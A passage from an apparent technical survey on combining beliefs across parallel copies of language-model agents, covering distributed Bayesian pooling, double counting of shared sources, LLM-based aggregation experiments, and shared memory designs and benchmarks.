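Under this rule, evidence still returns to copies that already have it, but its total weight across the copies doesn't grow. In the line A–B–C, A and C each give their own belief a weight of 2/3 and B's a weight of 1/3, while B weights all three beliefs equally. The table shows the exponent on A's memo in each copy's belief.

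| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.333 | 0.185 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Each row of the weight matrix sums to one because the weights are balanced, meaning that the weights each copy gives out sum to one, as do the weights it receives. The memo spreads through the swarm, and no copy counts it more than once.

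Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, prove that such a swarm settles on the hypotheses that best fit all the copies' observations. They assume the following:

- **Observations:** each copy's observations follow a fixed distribution and are independent across rounds and copies. A copy may randomly miss some rounds.
- **Weights:** the weights are balanced, each copy gives itself some weight, and no weight in use falls below a fixed minimum.
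- **Links:** links work in both directions and may come and go, but over every block of B rounds they connect the whole swarm.
- **Beliefs:** at least one best hypothesis starts with a positive probability at every copy, and any observation that can occur has at least a minimum probability under every hypothesis.

Every copy's belief in every other hypothesis then goes to zero with probability one. They also bound the speed. For any chosen small chance of failure, after enough rounds the belief in a wrong hypothesis in round k is at most

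exp(γ₁ − kγ₂/2).

Here γ₁ is a start-up delay that depends on the network and the initial beliefs. The rate γ₂ is the expected log likelihood ratio per round in favour of a best hypothesis over its closest rival, averaged over the copies.

Agents doing research rarely satisfy the first assumption. A copy usually finds the most useful documents early, so its evidence doesn't arrive at a steady rate. But how the exponents spread depends only on the weights and the links, not on that assumption. The assumption about zeros matters more in practice, because one copy's zero eventually spreads to every other copy.

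### Learning at the average rate

The 1/n factor implicit in γ₂ greatly slows the swarm's learning. Suppose that in each round three copies each find a separate item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. A single agent that read everything would multiply its odds by 8 each round. In the swarm, each copy's odds only double, just as if it were working alone. If both start at odds of 1:4, after four rounds the single agent reaches 1,024:1, a probability of 0.999, while each copy reaches 4:1, a probability of 0.8.

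The swarm still benefits because averaging evens out the luck of individual copies. If the baseline is even and the beliefs have fully mixed, the swarm's log odds are the single agent's divided by n, so both favour the same answer. An operator who only wants to know which answer is more likely can use the swarm's belief unadjusted. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results showing that, with independent observations, the chance that a copy picks the wrong answer falls at the same exponential rate as for an optimal central system.

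They also prove that two error probabilities can fall at the same rate and still differ greatly. For example, 100e⁻ᵗ falls as fast as e⁻ᵗ but is always a hundred times larger. Every decentralised method has some gap of this kind while observations keep arriving, because the latest ones from distant agents are still on their way. Depending on the network, the gap can be orders of magnitude. If the copies can stop searching and let the last messages arrive before they decide, this particular gap disappears.

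An operator who needs a probability has to undo the averaging. Since the exponent on each likelihood ratio tends to 1/n, each copy can raise the ratio for its own new evidence to the power n before updating on it. For the bridge, the ratios of 4, 6 and 2 become 64, 216 and 8, and multiplying them by the prior odds of 1/4 gives the copies starting odds of 16, 54 and 2. Mixing then brings the copies to the geometric mean of these odds, which is the cube root of 16 × 54 × 2 = 1,728, or 12.

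The scaled beliefs are badly overconfident until they have mixed. A starts at odds of 16, although its memo supports odds of only 1. After one round on the line, the copies are at 24, 12 and 6, and after ten rounds they are at 12.2, 12 and 11.8. Exchanging unscaled beliefs and correcting only the final answer is safer. The correction divides the settled odds by the baseline, raises the result to the power n and multiplies by the baseline. But the correction also magnifies any remaining disagreement. With 200 copies, a 1% error in the settled odds becomes an error of a factor of 7.

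The correction requires the right value of n, the number of copies. If the three bridge copies think there are four of them, they reach 0.978 instead of 0.923, and if they think there are two, they reach 0.768. The correction also removes the log pool's protection against overlap, because the scaled version is the baseline-corrected product computed across a network.

Large swarms also mix slowly. In Nedić and colleagues' bound for a fixed network with a standard choice of weights, the start-up time grows as n² log n. They reduce this to n log n with a rule in which copies also use beliefs from the previous round, but every copy then has to know an upper bound on n that isn't much larger than n.

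### Copies that join, leave or resend

Channel filters handle interruptions well. If a link goes down, the copies at either end keep collecting evidence, and the first message after the link reopens brings the other side up to date. A repeated message is harmless if it contains the sender's whole belief and not just the change since the last message.

A lost message can cause a larger error. Suppose A sends B its odds of 1 and the message is lost, but A's end of the link records it as delivered. When B reports odds of 1.5, A assumes those odds already include the memo and calculates 1 × 1.5 / 1 = 1.5, when the evidence supports 6. A should therefore update the link's memory only after B confirms receipt.

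The memory for a new link should start at whatever the two copies already share. Suppose the A–B link fails and the copies replace it with one from A to C, when A and C are both already at 12. If the new link's memory started at the baseline, A would count everything C knows as new and jump to 12 × 12 / 0.25 = 576. The memory should start at 12 here, but the shared value may be unknown if the failure came halfway through an exchange. In that case, a conservative merge is a sensible way to handle the first message. The starting memory needs the same care when an operator copies A in the middle of a task and links the two.

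In log-linear learning, the theorem covers temporary dropouts as long as the weights stay balanced. When a copy leaves for good, some evidence is lost. If A leaves the line after one round, its memo survives only in B's belief, with an exponent of 1/3. B and C then settle at 1/6 each, and scaling by the original n of 3 brings this to 1/2, so the memo counts as a ratio of 2 instead of 4. When a copy resends its belief, the new message must replace the earlier one. If the receiver pools it as though it came from another neighbour, the weights are no longer balanced and the sender's evidence counts for too much.

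Tagged evidence is the easiest to manage. A new copy can get a record of the evidence from any neighbour, and an item isn't lost when the copy that found it leaves, as long as another copy already has it.

Copies that meet only occasionally may also do better if they don't merge beliefs every time they meet. *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (2026) treats the decision whether to merge as a choice between exploring further and exploiting what the team already knows.

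### Swarms of language models

Little published work from 2025 or 2026 applies channel filters or log-linear learning to language-model agents. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses similar arithmetic. In one task, three agents each see a private sensor reading that is 70% reliable, and all three see the same inspection. Software then combines their forecasts, using a correction based on a forecast from the public information alone. But the agents report to a central combiner and don't exchange beliefs with neighbours.

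Most of the network studies let models revise their beliefs after reading their neighbours' messages, then test whether a standard averaging model describes the result. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this directly in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In each of 73,080 exchanges, a model started with a belief in a claim, saw another agent's belief and gave a revised one. Some revised beliefs fell outside the range between the two beliefs, and some moved away from the other agent's. No averaging rule with non-negative weights can reproduce either result. The wording of a message also changed its influence.

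The models also drifted, and even a small drift can accumulate over many rounds. If each round of exchanges raises the average belief in a false claim by one percentage point, a swarm that starts at 20% approaches certainty after 80 rounds without any evidence. In Dhayalkar's simulations of 10,000 agents, populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims, and network connectivity made almost no difference. These models are small and far behind the frontier, so the size of the drift may not carry over to stronger models.

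*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes the closest counterpart to the ring at the start of this section. Three agents answered a multiple-choice question, and each saw only the previous agent's output. In one example, the probability of the correct answer rose above every agent's starting value. This isn't clear evidence of data incest, because the rise could have come from a neighbour's good argument as well as from counting the same reasons more than once.

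*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) cautions that fixed, balanced weights leave out the effects of verbosity and persuasive language. Balanced weights stop evidence from growing as it circulates, so an operator shouldn't leave the weighting to the models. A model can estimate the likelihood ratio of its own new finding, and ordinary software can do the pooling, scaling and division.

Prose messages are harder to control because a summary can repeat a claim without its source. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim can enter a neighbouring agent's context, be mistaken for evidence and gain credibility each time it reappears. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge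 with access to the original material reviewed the answers. The paper suggests recording in each summary which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

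## Having a language model do the merge

Many systems that run copies in parallel count votes or ask a language model for an answer based on the copies' reports, instead of using a pooling formula. A model can merge things that a formula can't, such as a contractor's letter and a budget notice that give different dates for the same delivery. But it can also count one memo three times without anyone noticing, because its answer doesn't show how much weight it gave each report.

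### Votes, summaries and full logs

In a common arrangement, each sub-agent works in its own context and returns a summary to a lead agent. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup in current coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. The lead agent doesn't see most of what the sub-agents read.

In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with several other ways of turning multiple attempts into one answer. They ran eight copies of one agent on each of 806 questions from six benchmarks.

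A majority vote did poorly when the answer was hard to find. On BrowseComp, a set of factual questions that take many web searches, GLM-4.7-Flash was right in 27% of single attempts. At least one of its eight attempts was right on 59% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 33%. The vote gives a copy that found nothing and guessed the same weight as one that found the decisive page. Taking the most confident copy's answer instead raised the score to 51%.

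Lee and colleagues' own method, AggAgent, uses another agent to do the merge and lets it search the copies' full work logs. The logs are too long to load at once, so the agent starts with only the question and some statistics about each log. It has tools to fetch the final answers, search one log for keywords, read a range of steps and submit a result. It usually looks at the final answers first to see where the copies disagree, then opens the logs to check the disputed claims against what the copies' searches returned.

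The table shows average scores over the six benchmarks. The same model produced the eight attempts and, where needed, combined them.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 | |
| Majority vote | 32.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 | None |
| Most confident copy | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 | None |
| Model reads final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 | 3.7% |
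| Model reads summaries | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 41% |
| Agent searches full logs | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 5.7% |

The vote's average includes single-attempt scores for long reports and questions with several answers, because voting doesn't work on them. Writing summaries took a lot of compute because a model had to read every log in full. The summaries helped with factual searches but hurt on written reports. On a set of hard medical questions, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 8.7 in a single attempt, 7.4 when it combined summaries and 28.0 when it searched the logs. Using a stronger model to combine the attempts also helped. On one benchmark, MiniMax-M2.5 combined GLM-4.7-Flash's eight attempts and answered more questions correctly than those attempts had between them.

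*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) also improves on voting by comparing the agents' reasoning, but only at the points where it diverges. It reports accuracy up to 5% higher than a majority vote and up to 3% higher than a model acting as judge. *Beyond Majority Voting* keeps the votes but proposes two rules for combining them that account for differences in quality between models and correlation between their answers. Copies of one model have the same quality, so only the correlation matters for them.

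None of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks requires a probability as an answer, so the scores don't show whether an aggregator counted a document twice. An aggregator can still do so when it has access to the originals, as the judge's errors in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* showed.

### Where conflicting facts disappear

A copy writing a summary has to decide what matters, which sometimes depends on what another copy found. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the effect on 11 document-review tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark for legal agents. They planted 73 conflicts by changing a number, such as a company's revenue, in some documents but not in others. A good report would point out these discrepancies.

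Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did each task twice under each of three arrangements, with about the same spending. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read the documents itself or delegate reading to workers. In the third, the lead had to delegate all the reading and couldn't open the documents.

| Share of conflicts where... | Single agent | Optional delegation | Mandatory delegation |
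|---|---|---|---|
| The agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Agents that were required to delegate found the most evidence but flagged the fewest conflicts. The workers had collectively read both conflicting revenue figures in 301 cases, but their reports included both in only 106. A worker who has seen only one version of a figure sees nothing unusual about it.

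The loss was worst when the two figures went to different workers. The teams then flagged 10.0% of the conflicts, while a single agent flagged 18.9% of the same ones. When one worker had read both figures, the teams flagged 34.2% and the single agent 22.5%. When both figures reached the lead, it flagged 72.2% of the conflicts if one worker had supplied both, but only 17.1% if the figures arrived separately.

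The researchers didn't control which worker read which figure, and the single agent's lower score on the split cases suggests that those cases were somewhat harder. Mandatory delegation also changed several things at once, including the lead's access to the documents. The success of optional delegation is only weak evidence that workers help, at least for the two GPT models. With each of those models, the workers reported both figures in only 1 of 146 cases, so the lead must have done most of the useful reading itself.

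More discussion between agents may not recover the missing facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deliberative Illusion* that discussion itself makes agents lose facts they need to interpret an issue.

A probability can lose even more information than a summary does. Suppose the bridge will open on time if and only if two suppliers use the same standard for their bolts, and each supplier is equally likely to use either of two standards. Copy A finds out which standard the first supplier uses, and copy B finds out which the second uses. Neither fact alone changes the probability that the bridge will open on time, so both copies stay at 0.5, and the baseline-corrected product is 0.5. An agent that saw both facts would know whether the bridge will open on time. The formula fails because the two facts are not independent once we know whether the bridge will open on time.

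*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* tested both kinds of problem. In the machine-monitoring task, where the private readings were independent given the machine's state, corrected pooling of two models' probabilities gave the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of observations. In another task, where the agents had to judge whether separate specifications were compatible, pooling their probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, whereas sending the specifications themselves to a model got all 60 right. Two of the three models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so better estimates would not have supplied the information that their probabilities lacked.

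### An experiment with an exact answer

An aggregating model that receives all the reports still has to weigh them correctly. A common safeguard against double counting is an instruction to count each source only once. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested that instruction on problems where a short program can calculate the correct probability.

Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no state with a prior of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and two sources that are independent given the state. Each source produces three reports. In terms of the bridge, three copies have read one memo and another three have read a second memo. A source is right with probability a. Each report repeats its source's value, except that the value flips with probability e. A single report is therefore right with probability

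r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

which Shao and colleagues held at 0.65 in the main experiment. What they varied was the dependence δ, defined as the correlation between two reports from one source being right. Fixing r and δ determines the other two numbers:

e = [1 − √(1 − 4(1 − δ)r(1 − r))] / 2 and a = (r − e) / (1 − 2e).

When δ is 0, the sources are always right and every error comes from the individual reports, so all six reports are independent. When δ is 1, every report matches its source, so the three reports from one source are identical and two of them add no information. The experiment also used values of 0.3 and 0.6.

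The exact answer comes from averaging over what each source's value might be. For one source's three reports,

P(reports | yes) = a × P(reports | source is yes) + (1 − a) × P(reports | source is no),

and for "no" the weights a and 1 − a swap places. Multiplying the two sources' likelihood ratios by the prior odds gives the posterior.

In one of Shao and colleagues' example problems, the prior is 0.5 and δ is 0.3, which makes a = 0.749 and e = 0.199. The first source's three reports are all "yes", which has a likelihood of 0.387 if the state is yes and 0.135 if it is no, a ratio of 2.87. The ratio would be 6.4 for three independent "yes" reports and 1.86 for a single one. The second source's reports are two "yes" and one "no", which together have the same ratio as a single "yes" report, 1.86. The odds of yes are therefore 2.87 × 1.86 = 5.33, so the correct probability is 0.842.

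The model's instruction for each source was to "use only its earliest original report and count it once". Both earliest reports here are "yes", so the rule gives odds of 1.86 × 1.86 = 3.45, or a probability of 0.775. If the second source's "no" had arrived first, the rule would have given 0.5. Treating all six reports as independent gives 0.922.

A program can calculate how much error each rule introduces before anyone runs a model. In the next table, error means the average squared difference from the exact probability.

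| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Error from treating all six as independent | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Error from using each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Error from using each source's majority | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

The first row plays the same role as the effective number of reports. The earlier formula for normally distributed errors gives 1.88 and 1.36 at the two middle levels, which are slightly too high for these yes-or-no reports.

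Counting each source once is exact only when the reports are identical. When the reports are independent, it discards four of the six. Taking each source's majority also counts each source once, but it loses less than half as much at δ = 0 because a stray early report can't determine the source's vote. Copies of one model reading the same memo are probably nearer the right-hand side of the table, where the instruction loses little. In Bara's experiment, treating 32 reports from one source as independent made the merge badly overconfident.

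### What the instruction did to four models

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 problems to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Each model answered every problem with and without the instruction, and the prompt included all six reports in both cases.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly needed the instruction, since without it each was within 0.001 of the exact answer on all but one or two of the problems. When given the instruction, they followed the rule just as precisely on every problem and so reproduced its error. At δ = 0, this raised their average squared error from almost zero to 0.044, equivalent to being off by 0.21 in probability. The increase was about half as large at δ = 0.3, and there was none at δ = 1.

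Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted on its own, giving three identical reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones at δ = 1. The instruction raised its error by 0.030 at δ = 0 and by 0.007 at δ = 0.3, but lowered it by 0.010 at δ = 0.6 and by 0.030 at δ = 1. Haiku followed the rule almost equally often at δ = 0 and δ = 1, on 727 and 729 of 744 problems, so differences in compliance can't explain why the instruction hurt at δ = 0 and helped at δ = 1.

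GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, often repeated the prior as if there had been no reports. At δ = 0, the instruction lowered its error from 0.079 to 0.065, even though its answers matched the rule on only 165 of 744 problems. On 164 of those 165, the rule's answer happened to be the prior. The instruction made Luna use more of the evidence without making it follow the rule. At the other levels of δ, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

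These differences come partly from the settings, since Opus and Sol reasoned before answering while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. Haiku could still write out some working before its answer, which seems to have helped. In a later run on 998 of the problems, the prompt allowed only the answer, and the number of Haiku's answers within 0.001 of the exact one fell from 375 to 75. An operator who forbids written working to save money may get a less accurate merge.

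Two other prompts did less harm. Sorting the reports under source headings changed the average error by less than 0.002. A note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting, without giving numbers or a rule, raised none of the four models' errors by more than 0.0002. It usually didn't help much, and the count-once instruction helped Haiku more than the note did when the dependence was high.

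Shao and colleagues preregistered two main tests. Averaged over the four models, the weight given to agreeing sources responded to the dependence between them, mostly because of Opus and Sol. The effect of the source headings did not detectably differ between δ = 0 and δ = 1. The effects of the instruction on each model are descriptive, though for Opus and Sol they match the loss calculated in advance.

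### The paired test and its limit

Checking whether a model follows an instruction would have ranked these four in the wrong order at δ = 0. The models that followed it best lost the most. What an operator needs to know is whether the answers improve, so Shao and colleagues compared each model with itself on the same problems:

gain = average of (plain answer − exact answer)² − (instructed answer − exact answer)².

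The error after the instruction is the sum of the rule's own error, the model's average squared departure from the rule, and a term that is negative when the departures point towards the exact answer. For Luna at δ = 0, the first two terms are 0.044 and 0.034, which add up to 0.078. Its actual error was 0.065, so its departures tended to point towards the exact answer. An instruction can remove at most the model's original error, which is why there was nothing to gain from instructing Opus and Sol.

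Operators rarely have exact answers, but the test also works with past questions whose outcomes they know. In the formula, they replace the exact answer with 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a bridge did open late, and the model gave that a probability of 0.9 without the instruction and 0.8 with it, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, so the instruction raised the error by 0.03. One question shows very little, since a sensible forecast sometimes favors the wrong outcome. Over many questions the luck averages out, because the model saw the same evidence both times, but this takes more questions than the version with exact answers.

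The experiment's main limitation is that the prompt included a description of how the reports arose. It gave the prior, a, e, r and δ, and identified which reports shared a source. With this information, the task is a calculation, and an operator who had it could run the program instead. The results for Opus and Sol show that those models can do the calculation, but not that they could judge from two real documents how much the second adds to the first.

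In a smaller follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld a, e and δ and described the dependence only in words. Opus then came within 0.001 of the original exact answer on 319 of 998 problems, and Sol on 435. Both had done so on all 998 when they had the numbers. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the models no longer had enough information to find the exact answer. The follow-up was also exploratory and ran at a different time from the original test.

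### Recognising a shared source and acting on it

To merge findings from real documents, a model first has to notice when two reports share a source, but noticing is often not enough. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using medical trials, which often lead to several papers. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model had the main paper from a trial called STRIVE and then received either a later analysis of STRIVE or a paper from a separate trial, ARISE.

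When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly which paper was independent, it chose correctly in all ten tries, and it did the same for two other drug treatments. When they instead asked it to combine the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all 15 tries. It handled exact repeats correctly. Using the later paper was reasonable, since such a paper can add useful detail, but the model should not have counted it as another study.

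In two further cases, an instruction to combine evidence by trial reduced GPT-5.5's mistakes from 4 in 5 tries to none, and the model still counted the truly independent trial every time. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the mistake in every try even with the instruction. The study covers few cases. It also asked each question about independence in a separate conversation from the matching request to combine the evidence, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have used its own answer if both had been in the same conversation.

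*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found the same gap across 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. In some scenarios, two sources disagreed and one had a better track record. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records made no difference to which source it believed. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and changed which source it believed whenever the records were swapped.

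Models' responses to shared evidence also depended on the setting. In one set of scenarios, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 percentage points when two speakers relied on separate observations instead of the same one. In another set, which also varied the sources' records and the quality of the evidence, the same change shifted its choices by less than one point. These scenarios had no single correct choice, so a larger shift isn't necessarily better, but a model that handles shared evidence well in one prompt may ignore it in another.

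The way software lays out the evidence can also change the answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same words in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting text from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Part of the effect came from the extra headers and labels. With those held constant, the effect was still positive in every comparison but never more than 13 points. In another test, with invented products, some of the effects reversed, depending on the model and the order of the records.

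A pipeline that splits a long memo into pieces for easier reading may therefore give it extra weight by accident. Liu and colleagues propose having software group the records before the model sees them. They also prove that the number of groups is not enough information, because two groupings can have the same count but combine different facts. The content of each group must therefore be kept.

Telling a model that reports share a source has mixed effects. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged claims about invented people. A note that ten identical reports were reprints of one wire story lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of false claims to 20%, but two smaller models, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, showed no significant change. These are older models. Such notes can also weaken evidence that should count. Shao and colleagues cite a result from *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and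 colleagues, 2026) in which statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds, which would lower a likelihood ratio of 4 to about 3.5 to 3.8. That loss is small for one document but would compound over many.

### Dividing the work between code and model

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, argues that interpreting a source and combining several interpretations are different jobs, and that a model should do the first and fixed arithmetic the second. In Wu's design, the model returns the hypothesis, a reliability grade, the reason for that grade and the provenance for each source.

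The arithmetic still has to be right. Wu warns against acting whenever a count passes a fixed threshold, because the meaning of a count depends on the number of sources. Suppose an operator acts when three copies favour a late opening. The baseline odds are even, and each copy has a separate finding that is right 80% of the time. If only those three copies reported, the probability of a late opening is 0.985. If five reported and two disagreed, it is 0.8. If seven reported and four disagreed, it is 0.2. Adding up the log-likelihood ratios, including the negative ones, avoids this problem.

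An archive-search system called *TRACE*, unrelated to the memory system of the same name, divides the work in a similar way. Code counts how many sub-searches accepted each document, and a model orders only the documents with equal counts. *TRACE* treats acceptance by several sub-searches as convergent evidence. That is reasonable for deciding which documents to show first, but several runs of one model can accept a document for the same mistaken reason, so a formula shouldn't treat the acceptances as independent votes.

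For the bridge, the operator's software can log what each copy opened, remove exact duplicates and group the remaining passages by evidence root. The memo then appears only once in the model's input, so the model doesn't need instructions to avoid double-counting it. The model reads each group as a whole and estimates one likelihood ratio for it. Code multiplies these ratios by the baseline odds, as in a merge of evidence records. The model's judgement affects only the ratios, so if the result looks wrong, the operator can see which ratio to question.

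Code is better than a language model for the merge when the hypotheses are fixed, the operator knows the baseline, and the record shows which findings come from the same source. Even the best models in Shao and colleagues' experiment only matched the program.

The model has to do more of the merge when facts mean something only in combination, as with the bolt standards or the planted revenue figures. It should then receive the facts themselves, or search the full logs, instead of working from probabilities or short summaries. Software can help by collecting every dated or numerical claim from the copies' reports and listing any quantity that has two different values. This check misses any figure a copy left out, so each copy should return all the relevant figures it read, not just the ones that seemed important. A model is also the only practical option for merging long written reports,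 and often for judging whether two undocumented articles came from the same press release.

An operator who lets a model produce the final probability can easily check whether the order of the reports affects it by shuffling them and asking again. Some models are very sensitive to order. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's scenarios, the order of the text shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 percentage points but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2. The operator should also run the paired test on past questions for any instruction about double counting, and repeat it whenever the model or the prompt changes. The test costs very little on short problems like those of Shao and colleagues, who paid 43 cents for about 14,400 answers from GPT-6 Luna and $80 for as many from Claude Opus 5.5.

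## Building a memory that many copies write to and read from

On long tasks, copies often share a memory that any of them can write to and search. A finding stays available after the copy that made it has stopped, and other copies don't have to repeat the work. But a copy may read a claim in the memory and write it back in its own words. The next reader then finds two entries based on a single piece of evidence.

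Suppose copy A reads the engineer's memo, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, and writes an entry about it. B reads the entry and writes that the schedule has slipped. C reads both entries and writes that reports agree on a late opening. A reader who treats the three entries as independent evidence gets odds of 0.25 × 4³ = 16, or a probability of 0.94, when the memo supports only 0.5. Any copy can restate any entry in a shared store at any time, whereas evidence in a ring of copies has to travel round the links to get back to its source. Copies started next month will also find the restatements in the store.

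In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of write-back in the simplest case, a single agent. For each of 190 questions, they planted in the agent's memory an answer taken from a different question. In one condition they left the planted answer alone, in another the agent retrieved it six times, and in a third the agent also wrote a derived version back after each retrieval. They measured how much of the agent's search results the planted answer and the versions derived from it took up, giving more weight to higher-ranked and more similar results.

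Retrieving the planted claim without writing anything back left its share at about 0.39, but six write-backs raised it to 0.93. After the researchers added the correct answer, the planted claim's share fell only to about 0.7, and it stayed near 0.66 through 30 more searches in which the agent wrote nothing. Final answers were right 98% of the time without write-back and 64% to 68% of the time with it, depending on which of four memory systems the agent used. The researchers forced the write-backs, so these figures show how much harm write-backs can do, not how often agents make them unprompted.

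### What to store

Many agent memories hold conclusions or lessons, which a language model rewrites as new material comes in. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that repeated rewriting can make such a memory worse than none. They took 19 abstract visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without a memory, gave it the correct solutions one at a time, and had it update a written set of lessons after each. With those lessons, the model solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle.

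In a related experiment, the researchers restricted what the model could see or do when it updated its memory.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only added entries, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted entries but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added entries, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records | 76.6% |

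Hiding the earlier entries made a large difference, because a model that can see an early mistake tends to build on it. An operator running copies can take the same precaution by having a copy assess a new document before it sees what the others have concluded, so that its likelihood ratio reflects the document and not the shared memory.

Stronger models have the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory. With full control over its own memory, it peaked at 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. These memories held lessons for solving puzzles, not beliefs about the world, so the size of the loss may be different for beliefs. But a store of conclusions about a bridge has the same weakness, since each rewrite starts from the previous one and may drop a detail that a later reader needs.

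The safer design lets agents revise their conclusions but not the recorded evidence. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises its notes and plans but leaves the recorded history unchanged, so it can re-evaluate earlier conclusions. The drawback is that raw records grow for as long as the agent works. In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) store a summary of 15 to 20 words alongside the full output of each step. Agents see all the summaries and open the full output only when they need it.

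### What to admit

Fioresi and colleagues also tested whether a shared memory should accept everything. Three teams of agents worked on the same task in parallel with a shared memory, and a small trained model filtered which steps were added to it. With GPT-5.1 on AssistantBench, a set of realistic web tasks, the teams scored 24.0% without a shared memory, 23.0% when every step was added and 26.7% when the trained model filtered them. The average time per task fell from 1,389 seconds without a shared memory to 882 with the filtered one. On GAIA, another set of tasks that require tools, adding every step lowered the score from 47.9% to 44.2%, while filtering raised it to 49.1%.

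The trained model learned to admit steps to the shared memory if teams later used them in tasks that earned at least some credit. That is a good measure of usefulness, but it doesn't account for independence. Three teams that reuse the same web page will agree more often, so whoever combines their final answers should give that agreement less weight.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks false claims from their admission to a shared store through to the answers other agents give. In the live version of its Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents running the same model work for six rounds. Each round, an agent receives any documents assigned to it, sees the beliefs already in the store and proposes one-sentence claims. It must name the documents and stored beliefs behind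 each claim. An admission policy then admits the claim, asks for more evidence, keeps it private or abstains. Every agent can read an admitted claim from the next round on. At the end, another instance of the model, which has seen none of the documents, answers a question using only the store.

The researchers invented all the facts and fixed in advance which documents copy which. In one scenario, a web page reports that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another names Maro Dain. Two rounds later, local records confirm Kyle.

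They ran 100 configurations with each of four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5) and compared eight policies:

- **Admit nothing** and **admit everything** mark the two extremes.
- **Majority vote** admits a claim if a cited document supports it and nothing in view contradicts it.
- **Model as judge** has the same model that runs the agents decide.
- **Source-type gate** admits recent claims from documents labelled authoritative, such as official registers, unless something contradicts them.
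- **Independent-source vote** requires two supporting documents that aren't near-duplicates.
- **DEPEN** infers copying from how often sources agree and discounts the suspected copiers.
- **Review all correlated** sends claims with correlated support to review.

The last three made identical decisions with the three open models and similar ones with Claude, so the table shows only the independent-source vote. The ranges cover the four models.

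| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False final answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
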